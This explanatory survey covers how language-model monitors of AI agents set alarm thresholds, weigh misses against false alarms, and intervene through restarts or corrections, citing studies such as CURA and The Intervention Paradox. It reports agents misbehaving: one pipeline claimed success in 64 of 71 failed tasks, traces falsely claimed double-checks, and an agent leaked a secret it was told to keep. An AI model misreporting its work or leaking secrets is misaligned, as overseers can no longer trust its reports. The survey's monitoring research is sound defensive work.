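Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model tends to miss cases or raise false alarms. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined how language models decide whether to act. On a benchmark about when to call a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) but made opposite errors. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and Phi called it in most cases. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports miss rates and false-alarm rates separately for language-model monitors. Some small or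 older models, such as Qwen3-0.6B, miss many cases but raise relatively few false alarms, while GPT-5-Mini misses fewer cases and raises somewhat more false alarms.

A language model that answers only yes or no has no visible threshold, but it still has a criterion that small changes to the prompt can move. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that changing the order of the answer options moved models' criteria by 0.78 on average, and adding a sentence about the base rate moved them by 0.42. Sensitivity changed by only 0.16 and 0.13, in no consistent direction. In the table above, a shift of 0.78 would be enough to bring the strict monitor, which raises 16 false alarms, close to the original, which raises 90. An operator who rewrites a judge's prompt should measure its false-alarm rate again, even if the new wording seems equivalent.

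Operators can also move a model's criterion on purpose. Dong and colleagues did this by adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activations, and also by training a model to imitate its own altered copy, which caused no significant change in sensitivity. Temperature is a poorer control. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that raising it changed both sensitivity and criterion across 168,000 trials with three models.

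### Overseers that became more suspicious

When agents hand over their work, they often describe how they checked it. In *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested how such accounts, which they call procedural traces, affect a language model that reviews the work. A confident trace made some reviewers reject more correct work.

Each of the 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several requirements, such as a low price, good food and good service. The overseer saw the candidates, a set of real customer reviews, and an assistant's recommendation, which was either correct or broke exactly one requirement. A review that revealed the error was always on screen. Chen and colleagues varied the trace in four steps:

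- no trace
- a concise summary in four steps
- a detailed walk through each requirement
- a detailed walk that also claimed to have double-checked a requirement, which was false whenever the recommendation broke that requirement

They also varied whether each review had a label naming the restaurant it described. Five models judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgments. The table gives the pooled results for the reviews without labels.

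| Trace | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | About 1% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 0% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claimed double-check | 0% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Accuracy fell by ten points because the overseers became more willing to reject recommendations, not because they became worse at telling good work from bad. When they correctly rejected a recommendation, they named the requirement it had broken 98% of the time, so they were catching real errors rather than rejecting at random.

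Among 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the detailed trace prevents 7 misses and adds 105 false alarms, so it is worth having only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the trace makes the outcome worse by raising total errors from 202 to 300. Even without a trace, the overseers were more suspicious than equal weighting would justify. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion of 0, they would have made about 113 errors instead of 202.

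The figure of 15 is rough, because a miss rate of 1.4% represents only about four misses in the experiment. It also depends on half the recommendations being flawed. If only 1 in 10 were, the trace would prevent 1.4 misses per 1,000 recommendations and add 189 false alarms, so a miss would have to be 135 times as bad as a false alarm to justify using the trace.

Labelling the reviews cut the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds overall. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons overseers gave for rejecting correct work were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described, and with labels this reason disappeared. An agent team could avoid the same problem by recording the source and subject of each piece of evidence when one agent passes it to another.

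Even with labels, false alarms in the three open-weight models rose as the trace became more elaborate, from 5% to 30% for Gemma 3 27B, from 26% to 54% for MiniMax M2.5, and from 25% to 65% for Qwen3-Next 80B. In many of the remaining rejections, the model treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one that the restaurant failed. The trace had no significant effect on the two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, with or without labels.

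A threshold on stated confidence would not have helped with the worst overseer, Qwen3-Next 80B. Its stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it. Gemma's confidence was more informative, averaging 75.6 and 91.3 in the same two cases.

The experiment covered one assistant's work at a time, not a team's, and every error was in plain view. If an error takes effort to find, a trace might still hide it or help a reviewer find it.

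### Fixing a false-alarm budget

The cost rule requires two costs and a calibrated probability, and operators often have none of these. They may know only their false-alarm budget, which is how many false alarms they can handle. METR's 5% limit, which matched the time its staff had for review, is one such budget. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, formalizes the problem as finding the threshold with the highest recall among those that keep the false-alarm rate within the budget.

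A budget keeps the workload predictable however rare failures are, but the alarms may not be worth raising. When 1 run in 1,000 fails, the example monitor stays within a 10% budget and raises 999 false alarms for every 8 failures it catches. This is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 125 times as bad as a false alarm. A single budget also doesn't account for severity, so an operator with several monitors may want to give most of the budget to those that detect severe failures.

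### CURA

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) built a monitor around such a budget for a single-agent pipeline that operates a desktop computer. One model, qwen3.7-plus, checks whether the task is possible, plans it, and then carries it out with mouse, keyboard and code. On 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, the pipeline fully solved 290 and failed 71. It reported success in 64 of the 71 failures and never used the tool for declaring failure.

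CURA reads the log and the screenshots without calling any language model. At each step it calculates six signals:

- how often the agent's recent reasoning includes phrases such as "different approach" or "going in circles"
- how unusual the step's duration, length and effect on the screen are for that type of action
- how far the next screen differs from a prediction
- how many tokens the agent wrote
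- how the agent's visits are spread over different screens
- how new the current screen is compared with earlier ones

It puts the signals on a common scale and adds them up to give a score S for the step, with higher scores meaning more risk. A single odd step means little, so CURA keeps a running total with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + S − 0.5)

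The running total adds each step's score minus 0.5 and never goes below zero. If four steps score 0.2, 2.5, 3.0 and −1.0, the total starts at 0 and becomes 0, 2.0, 4.5 and 3.0. Ordinary steps pull the total back towards zero, but because it stops there, a long good stretch can't cancel out later trouble. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold, which is 16.97 for a 10% budget. The detector in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* uses the same kind of running sum.

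Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs, so they needed no examples of failure. They fitted the signals on some of these runs and kept the others for calibration. They started with a very high threshold and tested whether the calibration runs gave strong enough evidence that the false-alarm rate was within the budget. If so, they tried the next lower threshold, and kept the last one that passed.

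This guarantees with 95% confidence that no more than 10% of successful runs will raise an alarm at any point. The 95% refers to the choice of calibration runs, so about one calibration in twenty may produce a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the budget. Kumar and colleagues checked this by randomly splitting the successful runs 200 times. With a 10% budget, the false-alarm rate on unseen runs was above 10% in 4.5% of the splits.

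| False-alarm budget | CURA: false-alarm rate on unseen runs | CURA: recall | Token alarm: recall | Step alarm: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 14.0% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

The token alarm applies the same running sum to the token count alone, and the step alarm goes off after a fixed number of steps. At a 10% budget, CURA's recall is 0.41 compared with 0.34, a difference of about five of the 71 failures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CURA, because its figures come from repeated splits with unseen runs and the simpler alarms' figures do not. On the calibration runs, CURA's recall at this budget was 0.42, and half of the failures it caught had at least 31 steps still to go.

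CURA is more useful during a run than after it. Once a run is over, CURA's best combination of signals has an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.802 for the total number of tokens, and the difference is not statistically significant. Failed runs are longer, so total length is already a good sign of failure.

Kumar and colleagues then tested whether acting on the alarms helps. They reran 70 of the failures with a threshold set for a 20% budget. When the alarm went off, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, looked at the recent steps and either sent a short correction or made the agent plan again. The alarm went off in 38 reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. The same number succeeded when the stronger model planned every task from the start, but that meant using it in every run instead of only the 38 where the alarm went off. Kumar and colleagues estimate that ordinary variation between runs could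 account for 13 of the changed outcomes in each group. They also did not test interventions at random moments, so the experiment doesn't show how much the timing of the alarm contributed.

### What a budget guarantee leaves out

CURA's guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet it. CURA caught 61% of the failures in tasks that involved several applications, 22% in browser tasks and none of the five in media-player and word-processing tasks. It misses failures that look like normal work, such as when an agent quickly reaches a wrong answer or faithfully follows a bad plan.

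The guarantee also fails if new successful runs differ from those used for calibration. At the 10% budget, CURA flagged 10.8% of successful runs on tasks with several applications, compared with 6.6% overall. If the agent received only such tasks, the false-alarm rate might exceed the budget even with the same agent and monitor. When Kumar and colleagues kept the threshold but gave the pipeline a stronger planner, the false-alarm rate tripled. The threshold would need frequent recalibration for an agent team whose members, tools and tasks change often.

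Gao saw a similar problem in tests of monitors that read a single agent's internal activations. Thresholds meant for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks.

Gao also calculates how many successful cases are needed to guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate. If an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m successful cases, the chance that more than 5% of future successes will score higher is 0.95^m, which drops below 5% only when m reaches 59. By the same calculation, a 10% limit needs 29 cases and a 1% limit needs 299. The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent cases, too few to certify any threshold for a 5% or 10% limit.

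*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a guarantee that holds with high probability, like CURA's, from one that holds only on average. With an average guarantee, any one calibration can exceed the budget as long as others fall below it. This allows a less strict threshold, which raises recall. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used an average guarantee with a 10% budget and caught between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

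An operator can also set a limit on misses. Schirmer and colleagues did this for a monitor of mathematical reasoning. The misses stayed within the limit, but a low limit led to many false alarms. Calibrating for misses also requires a collection of failed runs. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on both misses and false alarms for a monitor that learns simple rules, such as raising suspicion when an agent repeats an action and the tool fails again. The bound on misses is useful only if the rules apply much more often in failed runs than in successful ones. In a test on a single coding agent, the measured false-alarm rate was 13.6%.

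### Graded responses

The choice so far has been between an alarm and silence, but an operator can respond in several ways, each with its own threshold. The mildest is to log the case. The operator could also ask for a second automatic check, send the case to a person, or stop the agent. Stronger responses prevent more harm but have greater downsides, so they require a higher probability of failure.

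In the next table, a failure would cause a loss of 500 and each response has an assumed cost and effect. The best response is the one with the largest expected saving after subtracting its cost.

| Response | Cost | Share of the loss it prevents | Best when the probability of failure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0 | 0% | Below 0.4% |
| Second check | 1 | 50% | 0.4% to 6% |
| Send to a person | 10 | 80% | 6% to 90% |
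| Stop the agent | 100 | 100% | Above 90% |

For a failure with a loss of 20, the second check is worthwhile only above 10%, and the two stronger responses are never the best choice. The threshold for stopping is high because stopping is assumed to cause a large loss, which includes the harm done by interrupting good runs. If that loss were only 20, stopping would be the best response above 10%.

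Logging prevents nothing by itself, but reviewers can sample the logged cases to find out whether the alarm threshold is too high.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) shows why a second check and a full stop need different thresholds. In the study, two agents shared a workspace. One held a secret, such as an access token, and was told not to reveal it, while the other asked for it over up to 20 rounds. The monitor was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations before the model writes its next output. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of outputs in harmless conversations.

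In tests with the model Qwen3-32B, the probe flagged 31 of the 38 outputs that revealed the secret (82%). It also flagged 5.5% of the outputs in conversations where the agent kept the secret. Of all its flags, 24% were real leaks. If each flag only sends one output for review, the workload is manageable. If each flag stops the agent, 59% of the conversations where the agent kept the secret would end early, because a typical conversation had 23 outputs that could raise a flag.

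A stricter threshold, chosen to stop only about 5% of innocent conversations, caught the first leak in 10 of 38 cases (26%). Raghav therefore suggests two thresholds for the same probe. Crossing the low one sends a single output for review before it takes effect, and crossing the high one stops the agent. The high threshold has to be set on conversations the probe was not trained on. When Raghav set it on the training conversations, it stopped 29% of innocent conversations instead of 5%.

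The second check also needs information that the first lacked. Raghav tried stopping the agent only when both the probe and a text monitor that read the same input raised a flag. At the same limit on wrongly stopped conversations, the best pair caught 9 of the 38 leaks, one fewer than the probe alone. A person, a stronger model or a check of the drafted message might do better, but Raghav did not test them. The reviewer would also have to know the operator's rules, because the probe flagged nearly every disclosure that came right after the agent read the secret, even when the agent had permission to share it.

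## What a false alarm costs when the system intervenes

The cost rule for alarm thresholds requires the cost of a false alarm as an input. Some software responds to alarms automatically by undoing a step, warning an agent or restarting the team. The operator then has to measure that cost, because an unnecessary response can ruin a run that was about to succeed.

### Recoveries and disruptions

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran single agents on the same tasks with and without intervention. A recovery is a task that fails without intervention and succeeds with it, and a disruption is the reverse. On one set of 100 questions, Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, had 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions.

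| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails without intervention | 35 | 7 recoveries | 42 |
| Succeeds without intervention | 11 disruptions | 47 | 58 |

The effect of intervening depends on these rates:

- p, the baseline failure rate, is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, here 42%.
- r, the recovery rate, is the share of those failures that intervention saves, here 7 of 42 (17%).
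- d, the disruption rate, is the share of successes that intervention ruins, here 11 of 58 (19%).

Recoveries make up p × r of all tasks and disruptions make up (1 − p) × d, so

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

For Qwen this is 7% − 11%, a loss of four percentage points. Rearranging the formula shows that intervention helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

At Qwen's rates, intervention would be worthwhile only if the agent failed more than 53% of the time. If intervention ruined successful runs at five times the rate it saved failing ones, that threshold would rise to 83%.

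### An accurate critic that did harm

The monitor in these experiments was a critic, a small language model that Vasudev and colleagues trained to predict after each step whether the agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on steps from tasks it had not seen in training. When the predicted probability of failure passed a threshold, normally 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning that it might lead to failure. An agent could take up to 15 actions and receive up to three interventions per task.

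Vasudev and colleagues tested both responses, each with and without calibrating the critic's probabilities. The benchmarks were HotPotQA (questions that require combining facts from several articles), GAIA (general assistant tasks, many of which need web searches or other tools) and ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulation). The last column gives the range across the four versions.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success without intervention | Success with intervention |
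|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

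No version improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax lost at least 25 points on both. The results for the other two agents on GAIA are uncertain because the test had only 30 tasks. Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA tasks and still did worse with intervention, so a high failure rate doesn't guarantee a benefit.

In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen had a failure rate of about 89%, a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. The threshold was therefore about 82%, and the formula correctly predicted a gain. In the full test the gain was at most 2.8 points, below the 4 points the experiment could reliably detect. The pilot was also small. An agent that fails 89% of the time succeeds on only five or six of 50 tasks in each pass, which is very little evidence about how often intervention ruins a success.

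With Qwen on HotPotQA, intervention lowered the success rate at every critic threshold tested. Thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 gave success rates between 43% and 54%, compared with 57% without intervention. The critic also did little better than chance. At its normal threshold the success rate was 51%, compared with 49% when the system intervened just as often but at random steps. The same critic scored 54.7% at this threshold in the main experiment, so differences of a few points may be noise.

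Despite its high AUROC, the critic had a very high false-alarm rate at the threshold used. In the set of 100 questions, 78 tasks used up all three interventions. Without intervention, 42 tasks failed and 58 succeeded, so the 78 must have included at least 36 (62%) of the tasks that would have succeeded anyway.

Even perfect prediction of failures would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated the effect of having the critic intervene only on tasks that fail without it. This eliminates disruptions by definition, but success on HotPotQA rises by only 4 to 8 points because the intervention saves about 11–18% of the failing tasks. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would add 7 to 11 points.

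That last comparison also shows how much outcomes vary by chance. If both are ordinary runs, an 11-point gain for Qwen means that about 11 tasks in 100 fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, and about as many do the opposite. Chance could therefore account for most of Qwen's 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, though not for MiniMax's collapse. A pilot should include two runs of the unassisted agent, to show how many recoveries and disruptions occur without intervention.

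The paper's counts of recoveries and disruptions are less reliable than its success rates. It reports that MiniMax loses 7.3 tasks for each one it recovers, but its table lists 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries. The table's counts for Qwen and GLM would even imply that intervention helped them.

The harm on HotPotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, on questions the agent would have answered correctly straight away. For example, Qwen immediately had the right answer when asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but the critic intervened. The agent then began a web search, which set off the critic again, and it ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, intervention raised the share of questions left unanswered from 3% to 46%. More informative warnings did not solve the problem. When the agent's own model wrote a warning that took the task into account,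 Qwen's success rate rose from 50% to 54%, still below its baseline, and MiniMax's fell from 37% to 25%.

### The monitor's part in the harm

Recovery and disruption rates depend on both the monitor and the response. If an intervention affects only the runs that the monitor flags, the rates can be split:

r = recall × share of correctly flagged runs that the intervention saves

d = false-alarm rate × share of wrongly flagged runs that it ruins

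In the example of 1,000 runs, the monitor correctly flags 80 of the 100 failures and wrongly flags 90 sound runs. Suppose the intervention saves 30% of the correctly flagged runs and ruins 30% of the wrongly flagged ones. It then saves 24 runs and ruins 27, so the success rate falls by 0.3 percentage points (2.4 − 2.7 = −0.3). The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Runs saved | Runs ruined | Change in success |
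|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 27 | −0.3 points |
| The monitor catches every failure | 30 | 27 | +0.3 points |
| The false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 5% | 24 | 13.5 | +1.05 points |
| The intervention ruins 10% of wrongly flagged runs | 24 | 9 | +1.5 points |
| Only 1 run in 100 fails | 2.4 | 29.7 | −2.7 points |

In this case, making the response gentler helps more than achieving perfect recall. The last row shows that as a team improves, an intervention whose benefits once equalled its harms can become harmful overall, even if the monitor and the response stay the same.

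Counting runs also leaves out severity. In the first row, intervention is still worthwhile if the failures it prevents are, on average, more than 1.125 times (27 divided by 24) as bad as the ones it causes. That is plausible for a monitor that looks for destructive commands, since a halted run usually does less damage than a deleted database.

### Restarting a team's conversation

An earlier study of agent teams, *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025), found that intervening helped with every model tested, the opposite of the intervention paradox. Its monitor measures how uncertain an agent is about its next action. A language model chooses each word from a probability distribution, and the monitor examines this distribution wherever the agent names one of its options. It calculates three statistics, including the entropy, which is high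 when the probability is spread over many words. A simple classifier combines some of these with the number of turns so far to estimate the chance that the team will succeed. If the estimate is too low, the system resets the communication channel, which deletes the team's messages, and the agents start again without knowing about the reset.

Most of the tests used WhoDunitEnv, a game in which agents share clues to identify a culprit. In the asymmetric version, one agent knows what the culprit looks like and the other knows what all ten suspects look like. The first agent can ask questions or end the game by making an accusation. In the symmetric version, every agent knows all 20 suspects but has only a few facts about the culprit, and any agent can end the game with an accusation. A single confused agent can therefore make the team fail. Resetting the channel restarts the game.

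The table gives the success rates in the asymmetric version, averaged over three or four runs of the same 180 games. Each agent had its own monitor, and the limit on resets applied to each agent separately. Barbi and colleagues had tuned the rate of random resets on other games.

| Model | No resets | Random resets | Monitor, limit of one | Monitor, limit of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 62.6% | 68.3% | 69.2% |
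| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.6% | 54.7% | 64.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 59.8% | 62.5% | 70.1% | 72.2% |

In the symmetric version, allowing at most one reset added 4 to 7 points, and allowing a second added nothing more. The monitors also helped in games easier or harder than the ones they were trained on. For example, a monitor trained for Llama on games with 10 suspects raised success by up to 17.4 points in games with 14. Games with resets took 1.4 to 1.9 times as many turns.

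The quality of the monitor made a large difference. When Barbi and colleagues replaced the best monitor with the one that scored second best on a validation set, the success rate with Qwen was 69.3%. With the worst monitor it was 62.0%, about the same as with random resets. Random resets used more turns (34) than the best monitor limited to one reset (32), so the best monitor's gain did not come simply from playing longer.

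To find out what set off the monitors, Barbi and colleagues reviewed 50 triggers from the asymmetric games with Llama:

| What the reviewers found | Share of triggers |
|---|---|
| An agent had shared false information | 48% |
| An agent kept asking about the same suspect | 16% |
| An agent had lost track of its role | 8% |
| An agent had forgotten a fact it had received | 4% |
| No identifiable problem | 24% |

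The last group may be false alarms, but 24% is a poor estimate of the share of alarms that are false, because a team can recover from a false statement and win, and a game with no visible problem can still end in a wrong accusation. With only 50 triggers, the share could also plausibly be from 14% to 37%. In a separate count for GPT-4o, a fifth of all games failed without any trigger. About 38% of its games failed, so the monitors seem to have missed roughly half of the failures.

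### Why a restart can do less harm than a correction

The two studies had similar failure rates, 30–43% on HotPotQA and 38–46% in the asymmetric game, so the baseline failure rate can't explain why intervening did harm in one and helped in the other. The difference may come from the type of intervention. Vasudev and colleagues made the agent redo one step or added a warning to its history, while Barbi and colleagues gave the team a fresh start.

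Suppose that every attempt at a task succeeds with probability s, independently of earlier attempts, and that the system restarts a flagged run once. The share of runs that fail and raise an alarm is (1 − s) × recall, and a restart saves a fraction s of these. The share that would have succeeded but raise a false alarm is s × false-alarm rate, and the restart ruins a fraction 1 − s of these. Subtracting the losses from the gains gives

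change in success = s × (1 − s) × (recall − false-alarm rate)

Under these assumptions, any monitor that flags failures more often than successes is useful. In the 1,000-run example, s is 90%. Restarting the 80 correctly flagged runs saves 72, restarting the 90 wrongly flagged runs ruins 9, and the success rate rises by 6.3 percentage points. With the mid-run intervention assumed earlier, the same monitor lowered it by 0.3 points. With restarts, a false alarm means doing the work again, with a 10% chance of failure.

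The formula fits the results of the asymmetric game fairly well. It predicts no gain from random resets, and the observed gains were small (0.6 to 2.7 points). To produce the gains seen with a limit of one reset, recall would have to exceed the false-alarm rate by about 27 percentage points for GPT-4o and 43 for the other two models, which is plausible for a moderately good monitor. The formula also implies that a second reset adds less than the first, because only runs that raise another alarm after the first reset can benefit. The fit is only rough, since each of the two agents could trigger its own reset.

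Barbi and colleagues also tested a monitor that reset only the step of the agent that had triggered it, much like the undone actions in the Vasudev experiments. Qwen's success rate fell from 59.8% to 56.6%. The drop is small enough to be chance, but resetting the whole conversation had raised the rate to about 70%. Resetting a single step may work less well because a misleading message remains in the channel, so the agent is likely to make the same mistake again.

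*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that starting again worked better than resuming from the point of failure, in single-agent runs that failed early. On the main model, restarting completed 58 of 60 goals correctly, compared with 47 for resuming, and used 22% less energy per successful goal. On Qwen3 4B, a smaller model, restarting completed all 40 goals correctly and resuming completed 24. Every run had a real failure, so the comparison doesn't show what happens after a false alarm.

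### Tasks that stay hard

The restart formula assumes that all tasks are equally hard, and it can be badly wrong when they are not. Suppose half of a team's tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A monitor that flags every hard task and no easy one has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The formula predicts a gain of 20 percentage points, but the real gain is zero, because a restarted hard task still has a 10% chance of success. The monitor separates hard tasks from easy ones but doesn't distinguish failing attempts from successful attempts at the same task.

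Real tasks can be even more uneven in difficulty. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a single coding agent attempt 150 software repairs eight times each. It succeeded every time on 77 repairs and never on 28. Its overall success rate was 68%, so if all the tasks were equally hard, a perfect monitor with one restart could add up to 22 percentage points. Applying the formula to each task separately gives only about 5 points.

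A practical test with the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, and the same kind of tasks is consistent with this. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to stop failing runs early. When the monitor was set to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, restarting from scratch raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. If all the tasks were equally hard, even a monitor that caught only half of the failing runs should have added more than 5 points.

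Wang and colleagues gave the new attempt the code changes from the stopped run as an optional, unverified patch, without the conversation that had produced them. Success rose to 71.8% under the same alarms. They had noticed that a written summary of the stopped run tended to lead the new attempt into the same faulty reasoning. With a stricter limit of 10% on wrongly stopped runs, the patch added 3 to 4 points for three models and used 21–37% more tokens.

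Shen and colleagues also tested where a run should stop. They restored each failed run to many of its intermediate states, let the agent continue several times from each, and measured how often it succeeded. A restart makes sense when a fresh attempt with the remaining steps is more likely to succeed than carrying on. Restarting at the point identified by these measurements raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the first mistake identified by a language-model judge lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. At two thirds of the steps that the judges labelled, the agent's chance of success had not dropped, and the newest judges also found mistakes in at least 8 of 10 successful runs. The measurements required an average of 331 continuations per run, so they are useful as a standard for comparison but impractical for monitoring.

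Agent teams can have the same problem. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran three team frameworks (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One) on 200 web tasks each. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. Restarting the failed runs up to three times rescued only 6.9% of them. If each restart had independently succeeded at the original 10.7% rate, three restarts would have rescued 29%.

A false alarm that triggered a restart on these tasks would also ruin about half of the successes it interrupted. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. Restarts would save few of the failures. Telling the team to reflect on its failed answer rescued 4.3% of the failures, and telling it to follow a critic's advice rescued 3.7%, neither of which was better than a plain restart.

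### Actions that a restart can't undo

A restart also works only if the team can go back to where it began. Barbi and colleagues used the simulation GovSim to test a case where it can't. Agents share a stock of fish, decide how much to catch, and then discuss their plans. The remaining fish double before the next round, up to the original stock. If the agents catch too many, the stock collapses. Fish already caught can't be put back, so an alarm only erased the latest discussion and let the agents hold it again.

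With Qwen-1.5-110B, the fish stock's survival rate over 12 rounds rose from 35% to 55%. That is a rise from 7 games to 11 out of only 20, and the margins of error are about 20 points either way. With GPT-4o, the stock survived in every game anyway, and the agents' efficiency at using it rose from 69% to 76%, again with overlapping margins of error. These results are encouraging, but they are much weaker evidence than those from WhoDunitEnv.

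Outside a simulation, an interrupted run can leave behind changes that cause new failures. If a purchasing team has already placed an order when a false alarm restarts it, the team may place the order again. Restoring the team's own records is not enough. Luan and colleagues rebuild the earlier part of a run by feeding the agents their tools' logged responses, and they warn that a logged message reporting a successful write doesn't recreate the data in the outside service. An operator can reduce the risk by restoring the service to a saved state or by running the monitor before actions that are hard to reverse.

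### Corrections that find the problem

Some mid-run corrections work much better than undoing a step or adding a general warning. In experiments by Luan and colleagues, fixed rules flagged symptoms such as repeated actions, ignored tool errors or a broken requirement, and a language model confirmed or rejected each one. The system then rebuilt the run up to the suspicious step, told the agent which symptoms it had found, and let the team continue. One such correction rescued 108 of the 536 failed runs (20.1%). A general instruction to check the work, given at a random step, rescued 3.7%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right step and how much came from naming the problem.

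The team runs in this test had all failed, so the test measured a recovery rate but no disruption rate. The missing rate hardly matters on these tasks, because only 64 of the original 600 runs succeeded, and the correction would save more runs than it ruined even if it ruined all 64. For a team that fails 10% of the time, the same recovery rate would save 2 runs in 100, and ruining more than 2.2% of the successful runs would outweigh that gain. The detector found something to correct in every failed run, but nobody has reported how often it would do so in successful ones.

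*ResonAct* (Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues, 2026) offers the best recent evidence from team runs that include successes. It describes a monitor that tracks repeated calls, tool failures and other signs of trouble. If a sign persists over several checks, a language model diagnoses the problem, and the system adds guidance to an agent's next prompt or authorises a retry. Chintada and colleagues tested the system on a ten-agent sales team and on an AppWorld team with an orchestrator and nine agents that each operate one app.

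| Team | Model | Healthy runs flagged | Tasks completed without → with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Granite-8B | 53.8% | 80.8% → 88.0% |
| Sales | Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 73.7% → 83.7% |
| AppWorld | Granite-8B | 73.0% | 2.0% → 7.1% |
| AppWorld | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 11.3% → 16.1% |

Task completion rose in all four tests, although the monitor flagged between 42% and 73% of the healthy runs. Even the sales team with Granite, which failed only 19% of its tasks, improved. A high false-alarm rate therefore need not make intervention harmful if the response does little damage to healthy runs. That damage can't be calculated from the table, because Chintada and colleagues labelled runs as healthy or failed by a different standard from task completion and don't report disruptions.

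The retries may account for much of the benefit. With the system, the sales team using Granite succeeded on 43 more of the 600 tasks, and 43 of the 44 whole-task retries the system started succeeded. Chintada and colleagues did not compare the system with plain retries or with guidance at random moments, so we don't know how much the diagnosis contributed.

Repairs cannot break correct runs if the check never flags them. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, the programs that recalculate an agent's answer flagged no correct runs. Returning each flagged run to an earlier state and applying the best repair raised the success rate over 120 single-agent runs from 52% to 73%. Simply retrying from the same state recovered 16% of the flagged runs, so the paper counts only recoveries beyond that as the repair's effect. The study also tested retries after alarms from its behaviour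 detector. Of five kinds of injected failure, these retries fixed only one, in which the agent had drifted from its goal.

*Sentry* (2026) uses the type of failure to decide whether to intervene and which repair to try. It can also retrieve lessons from repairs that worked on earlier tasks.

### Waiting before intervening

An agent may correct a real error without help, in which case intervening adds risk for no benefit. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), single agents recovered by themselves from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in desktop tasks and 66 of 201 (32.8%) in web tasks. The median recovery took two steps, so a short wait would avoid many unnecessary interventions.

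The team games show a similar pattern. Barbi and colleagues ran GPT-4o with the monitors on but the resets off. In games that succeeded, alarms usually came early, and the researchers suggest that the agents had made a mistake in their messages and then recovered. Later mistakes more often led to failure. This supports a stricter threshold, or a requirement for repeated alarms, in the first few turns.

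Waiting helps only if the agent is likely to recover. Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening before an agent's third step, a delay that recovered two to three points of the losses on the question-answering tasks. But on ALFWorld, Qwen succeeded on 7.9% of tasks when the system could undo actions from the start, 4.3% when it could do so only late in the run, and 5.8% without any intervention. A delay that protects a capable agent from false alarms can therefore remove most of the benefit of intervening for an agent that was going to fail anyway.

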